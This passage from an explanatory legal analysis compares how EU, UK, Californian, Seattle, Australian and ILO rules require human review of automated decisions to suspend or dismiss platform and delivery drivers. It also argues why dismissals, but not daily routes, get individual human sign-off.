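The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, protects the people SB 947 leaves out. Its rules on human oversight apply to both employees and self-employed people who work through digital labour platforms. The rules do not apply to an ordinary employer, such as a school district with its own bus drivers.

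Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Software may recommend closing an account, but a person has to decide before it closes. The rule has no exception for brief suspensions, so the automatic fraud suspensions that Uber defended as temporary would seem to break it.

Under the same article, platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. They must have enough staff to do this, with the training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or punish these staff for doing their job. If the staff find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may include changing or withdrawing the software.

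SB 947 has no comparable requirement to check the system as a whole. A reviewer in California could clear ten drivers flagged at the same locked gate, and the employer could still leave the faulty setting in place. But the directive gives little detail about how the person who closes an account should decide. Someone who clicks "approve" has arguably made the decision, and the company may employ different people to evaluate the system every two years and to handle the daily closures.

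Once an automated system has made or supported a decision, Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation and discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to do the job. If the platform closes or suspends an account or refuses pay, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If a worker requests a review, the platform must send a precise and well-supported reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

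Normandin waited 26 days for a refusal that did not mention the gates. Under Article 11, Amazon would have had to answer sooner and address his explanation. A platform could still give a detailed but wrong reply, and the driver would then need a court or an authority to enforce his rights.

A directive does not normally create duties for private companies until a member state puts it into national law. The EU gave its members until 2 December 2026 to do this, and many were slow. In August, Szabová (2026) reported in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the Czech government had published a draft law whose main provisions were expected to take effect on 1 January 2027, about a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).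 The German government was also considering whether to require platforms that use subcontractors to employ the workers directly.

Before the deadline, Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* said it was uncertain how member states would implement the rules. A driver in a country that misses the deadline can't usually rely on Article 10 against a private platform, although the European Commission can take the country to court. Until the country implements the rules, the driver has to use the older privacy law.

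### Privacy law and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule behind the Dutch cases against Uber, already applies to employees and contractors throughout the EU. The main exceptions to its ban on fully automated decisions with significant effects are for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still offer human intervention on request, but this review can come after the decision takes effect rather than before.

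In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would widen the contract exception in practice. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have taken it. Platforms could then argue more easily that their contracts require automatic account closures. The directive would still prohibit such closures in member states that had put it into force, so the amendment would make prompt national legislation more important for drivers.

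The United Kingdom has already gone further in this direction with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced a general ban on automating serious decisions with permission to automate most of them, subject to safeguards. The company must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, so the dispute over whether nominal reviewers count continues. But a British platform that openly uses software to suspend a driver can now comply by offering a review afterwards, and the driver may earn nothing while waiting for it.

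The EU's AI Act covers a broader list of decisions. It treats AI as high-risk if a company uses it to decide on promotion or termination, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers about the system before using it. The designer must build the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output.

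These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will cover route planning only where the program allocates tasks by drivers' behaviour or traits. A program that gives longer routes to drivers with fast delivery records may do this, but one that orders stops by distance and traffic does not. Where the duties apply, the Act requires people to oversee the system but not to approve each route.

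California's new privacy regulations, which Newsom cited in his veto, apply to this kind of automated decision from 1 January 2027. They cover contractors as well as employees, but only at businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law. A business that uses software in place of human judgment for decisions such as suspension or termination must tell people beforehand, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

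The regulations also set a fairly demanding test for human involvement. The human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company that meets the test is exempt from most of the rules on automated decisions. A Flex driver in California may have a right to an explanation or an appeal under these rules, even though SB 947 does not protect him.

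### Local, Australian and international rules

Laws written specifically for deactivation tend to describe the procedure in more detail. Seattle's ordinance, for example, sets a notice period and requires the company to hand over its records. SB 947 expressly allows local laws in California that protect employees at least as well, but cities would need separate rules to help contractors.

In Australia, the tribunal's power to award lost pay helps an innocent driver more than a penalty paid to the state would. But workers have no claim in their first six months, when they may be most likely to make mistakes or be blamed for them.

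The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, decided in 2025 to prepare a convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The proposals included explanations of automated decisions and human review when a platform suspends or closes an account. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a driver would usually still need national laws to enforce it.

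The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who it protects | Decisions | When a person acts | What the person has to do | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Employees in California | Discipline and dismissal | Before effect | Corroborate the output if the employer relied on it primarily | $500 per violation, and possibly punitive damages |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers in the EU, including the self-employed | Restriction, suspension or closure, and equivalent harm | Before effect, and again on request | Take the decision, and answer a request for review within two weeks | Set by national law, with privacy fines up to the GDPR's limit |
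| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone subject to the decision | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Before effect, or afterwards if an exception applies | Take a meaningful part, or reconsider on request | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK Act of 2025 | Anyone subject to the decision | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Usually after effect | Intervene on request | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
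| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | People affected by high-risk AI | Dismissal, monitoring and some task allocation | While the system is in use | Monitor the system and be able to override it | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Employees and contractors of larger businesses | Automated decisions on work, pay, suspension and termination | Often after effect | Hear an appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | About $2,700 per violation, more if intentional |
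| Seattle ordinance | App-based workers | Deactivation | Usually before effect | Investigate and disclose the records | Civil penalties and compensation |
| Australian code | Regular platform workers | Deactivation, including some suspensions | Usually before effect | Give reasons and consider the reply | Reactivation and lost pay |

Higher maximum fines do not necessarily protect drivers better. Privacy authorities can impose very large fines, but Uber's fine of August 2026 came six years after the first complaint. Australia offers smaller remedies, but one driver received a remedy within months.

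### Why dismissals get a reviewer and routes do not

None of these rules requires a person to approve an ordinary delivery route before the driver receives it, but SB 947, the directive and, with exceptions, the GDPR require human involvement before a dismissal or account closure.

Some legal limits apply to routes. SB 947 prohibits employers from using software to violate labour or safety law, which could cover a program that leaves no time for legally required breaks. The directive lets platform workers ask for an explanation of automated decisions about how their work is organized, and it prohibits systems that put undue pressure on platform employees. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's automatic allocation of trips as a decision serious enough to fall under Article 22. That ruling concerned which driver gets the work, and Article 22 would be much harder to apply to the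 order of stops within a day's route.

A law can regulate work without requiring review of each instruction, as California's rules on warehouse quotas do. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, employers must describe each quota in writing, may not set one that prevents workers from taking meal breaks or using the toilet, and may not punish workers for missing such a quota. A similar rule for delivery routes would forbid punishing a driver for missing a deadline that the planned route made impossible to meet.

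The practical case for the difference is strong. Suppose a company has 1,000 drivers who each work 250 days a year, and it dismisses 100 of them (invented figures). Spending ten minutes on every route and an hour on every dismissal would take:

Routes: 250,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 41,700 hours

Dismissals: 100 × 1 hour = 100 hours

Checking every route would keep more than 20 planners busy all year, and most of the routes they checked would have nothing wrong with them. A bad route usually wastes part of the driver's day, while a wrongful dismissal may cost months of income. Drivers can also correct some routing mistakes themselves if the company lets them. Testing the settings that many routes share does more good than glancing at each finished route.

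That argument assumes that the company tests its settings and that routes last only a day. Louisville's routes were meant to last a school year, and there were fewer than 600 buses. A law could reasonably require a test and sign-off for plans like that without requiring the same of a parcel company whose software recomputes a route every minute.

It also assumes that the review of a dismissal will catch any harm an unchecked route has done. This is uncertain under current law, because Article 10 requires a human to make the decision but does not require them to examine the route, and SB 947's reviewer may look only at the delivery record. A lawmaker could fix this by requiring the reviewer to find out whether the driver could have completed the work as planned. The wording of SB 947 allows for this, since a record of undelivered parcels is accurate but incomplete if it omits that the software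 sent the driver to a locked gate.
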